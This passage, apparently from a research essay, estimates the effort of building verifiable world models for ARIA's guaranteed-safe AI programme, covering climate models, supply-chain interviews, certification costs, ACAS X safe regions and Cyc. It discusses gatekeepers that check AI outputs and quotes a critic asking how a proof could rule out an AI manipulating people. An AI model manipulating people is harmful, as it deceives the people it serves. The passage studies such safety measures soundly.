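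Checking a model against reality is hard too. A commenter who worked on another climate model described a test run in which the North Atlantic nearly entered an ice age around 1850. The team worked hard to determine whether this was an error or something the real ocean could do, decided it was possible, and kept the result. A safety proof built on such a model would depend on many such judgements, which a proof checker cannot make.

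Climate models also cost money to run after they are built, and these costs are rising as scientists ask for finer detail, according to CMIP (2026), an international project that compares these models.

### ARIA's application teams

ARIA funded nine teams to do some early modelling in the fields where it hoped to use guaranteed-safe AI. It offered £5.4 million in total, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, or £600,000 per team if it split the money equally. That would pay for 2.4 to 4 researcher-years per team at £150,000 to £250,000 a year. The call was open to energy, clinical trials and telecommunications on the same terms, so teams in those fields face a similar limit.

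ARIA paid the teams to understand a problem, not to build a finished world model. It wanted them to find out what customers needed, and suggested that they also collect data and design tests for predictive models and controllers.

HASH, the start-up that studied pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 35 people by the end of April 2025, according to *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (Pickering, 2025). HASH says that by the end of the year it had held over a hundred interviews with more than 80 people at more than 40 companies. It asked how they worked, how they made decisions and what they considered critical to safety. It then built a library of supply chain processes and turned them into mathematical models with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams.

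If each interview took two working days, including preparation and writing up, a hundred would take about one person-year. Before the team began writing equations, the interviews would have used between a quarter and two-fifths of an average team's grant.

### Approval by a regulator

The recorded effort on seL4, HACMS and ACAS X covers engineering and proof but not a regulator's approval. At the rule-of-thumb price of $1,000 per line that Klein and colleagues cite for security products, certifying a million lines would cost $1 billion, about 40 times the highest estimate for proving them with AI. Certifying a gatekeeper of 10,000 lines would cost $10 million. If proofs become cheap, the cost of certification will still be a strong reason to keep the part that needs certifying small and separate.

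The rule of thumb is only a rough guide to other fields. Airliner software goes through a different process, based on the DO-178C standard, which requires more evidence where a failure would do more harm. Certification budgets also go largely to human work, some of which AI could now do.

ACAS X gives some idea of the time involved. Its designers published the method in January 2010, and in 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected airlines to start using the system around 2020. Those ten years include development and testing as well as approval. The project also had advantages that a grid controller would lack, such as an agreed definition of a near collision and an older system already in use on all large passenger aircraft.

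A regulator who relied on the ACAS X proof would have to accept each assumption behind it, including the perfect sensors. Those assumptions could remain in use for a long time, because Jeannin and colleagues wrote their safe regions as general formulas. When the developers changed the table, the team could repeat the comparison without a new proof. They also suggested checking each instruction in flight and replacing any that fell outside its safe region. The safe regions would then act as a gatekeeper, and a regulator could concentrate on a few formulas instead of a table with hundreds of billions of entries.

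### Whether the comparisons are fair

Proponents can reasonably object to the comparison with Cyc. Dalrymple rejected listing by hand the kinds of things that exist in the world, because the list would never end. ARIA's tools are meant to provide a common framework instead, in which experts and AI assistants write separate models that fit together. For instance, an epidemic model could provide a grid model with an estimate of how a lockdown would change electricity demand.

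Cyc can also be used to roughly estimate how much review would remain if AI wrote the model. Cyc took 2,000 person-years for 30 million assertions, or about six minutes per assertion at 1,500 hours a year. If AI wrote them all and three people each spent one minute reading every one, the review alone would take 1,000 person-years. Leaving most of the world out of the model would save more work.

Ammann proposes using models that set bounds on what can happen instead of predicting it. Her example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the developers found that three imaginary springs were a good enough substitute. She notes that this shortcut had no proven limit on its error, so the example shows that simple models can be useful but not that they can support a guarantee.

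Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such limits are feasible, unless they are too loose to be useful. Another critic asked how anyone would set limits on human psychology so that a proof could rule out an AI manipulating people, and how much valuable work would remain if the only answer was to keep AI away from tasks with that risk. Ammann partly agrees, and would not use the approach where the outcome depends on what particular people do, unless their differences average out, as they may when millions of households use electricity.

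For ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the limits on the intruding aircraft were tight enough to prove something useful within a narrow field, provided that the pilot's own aircraft was the more manoeuvrable. Engineers can similarly calculate whether a power grid's batteries and backup power can respond to the worst change in demand that the model allows, but nobody has a comparable limit on what an AI could persuade a person to do.

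### Evidence that AI makes modelling cheaper

Software has already reduced some of the work around models. Kheterpal and colleagues wrote a program that takes about half a second to turn the definition of a safe region into a formula that a computer can check quickly, a step people had done by hand in the ACAS X work. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) cut another ACAS X proof from over 200 steps to 16 by organising it better. Neither result depended on a language model, and in both cases people had already chosen the assumptions about how aircraft fly.

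The direct evidence for language models still comes from WorldCoder, which used small, artificial environments. Lenat and Marcus proposed, but did not test, combining language models with Cyc so that each could be used to catch the other's mistakes. A language model's claim would be suspect if it had no logical support, as would a logical conclusion that resembled nothing people have written.

None of this work measures how many hours people save when AI helps them model a real grid, hospital or supply chain. The saving should be largest where the science is already published, as in Easterbrook's case of rebuilding a known climate model. It may be much smaller for supply chains, where HASH had to ask more than 80 people how they make decisions. An AI system could conduct the interviews and draft the equations, but those people would still have to explain their work and check that the model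 describes it correctly.
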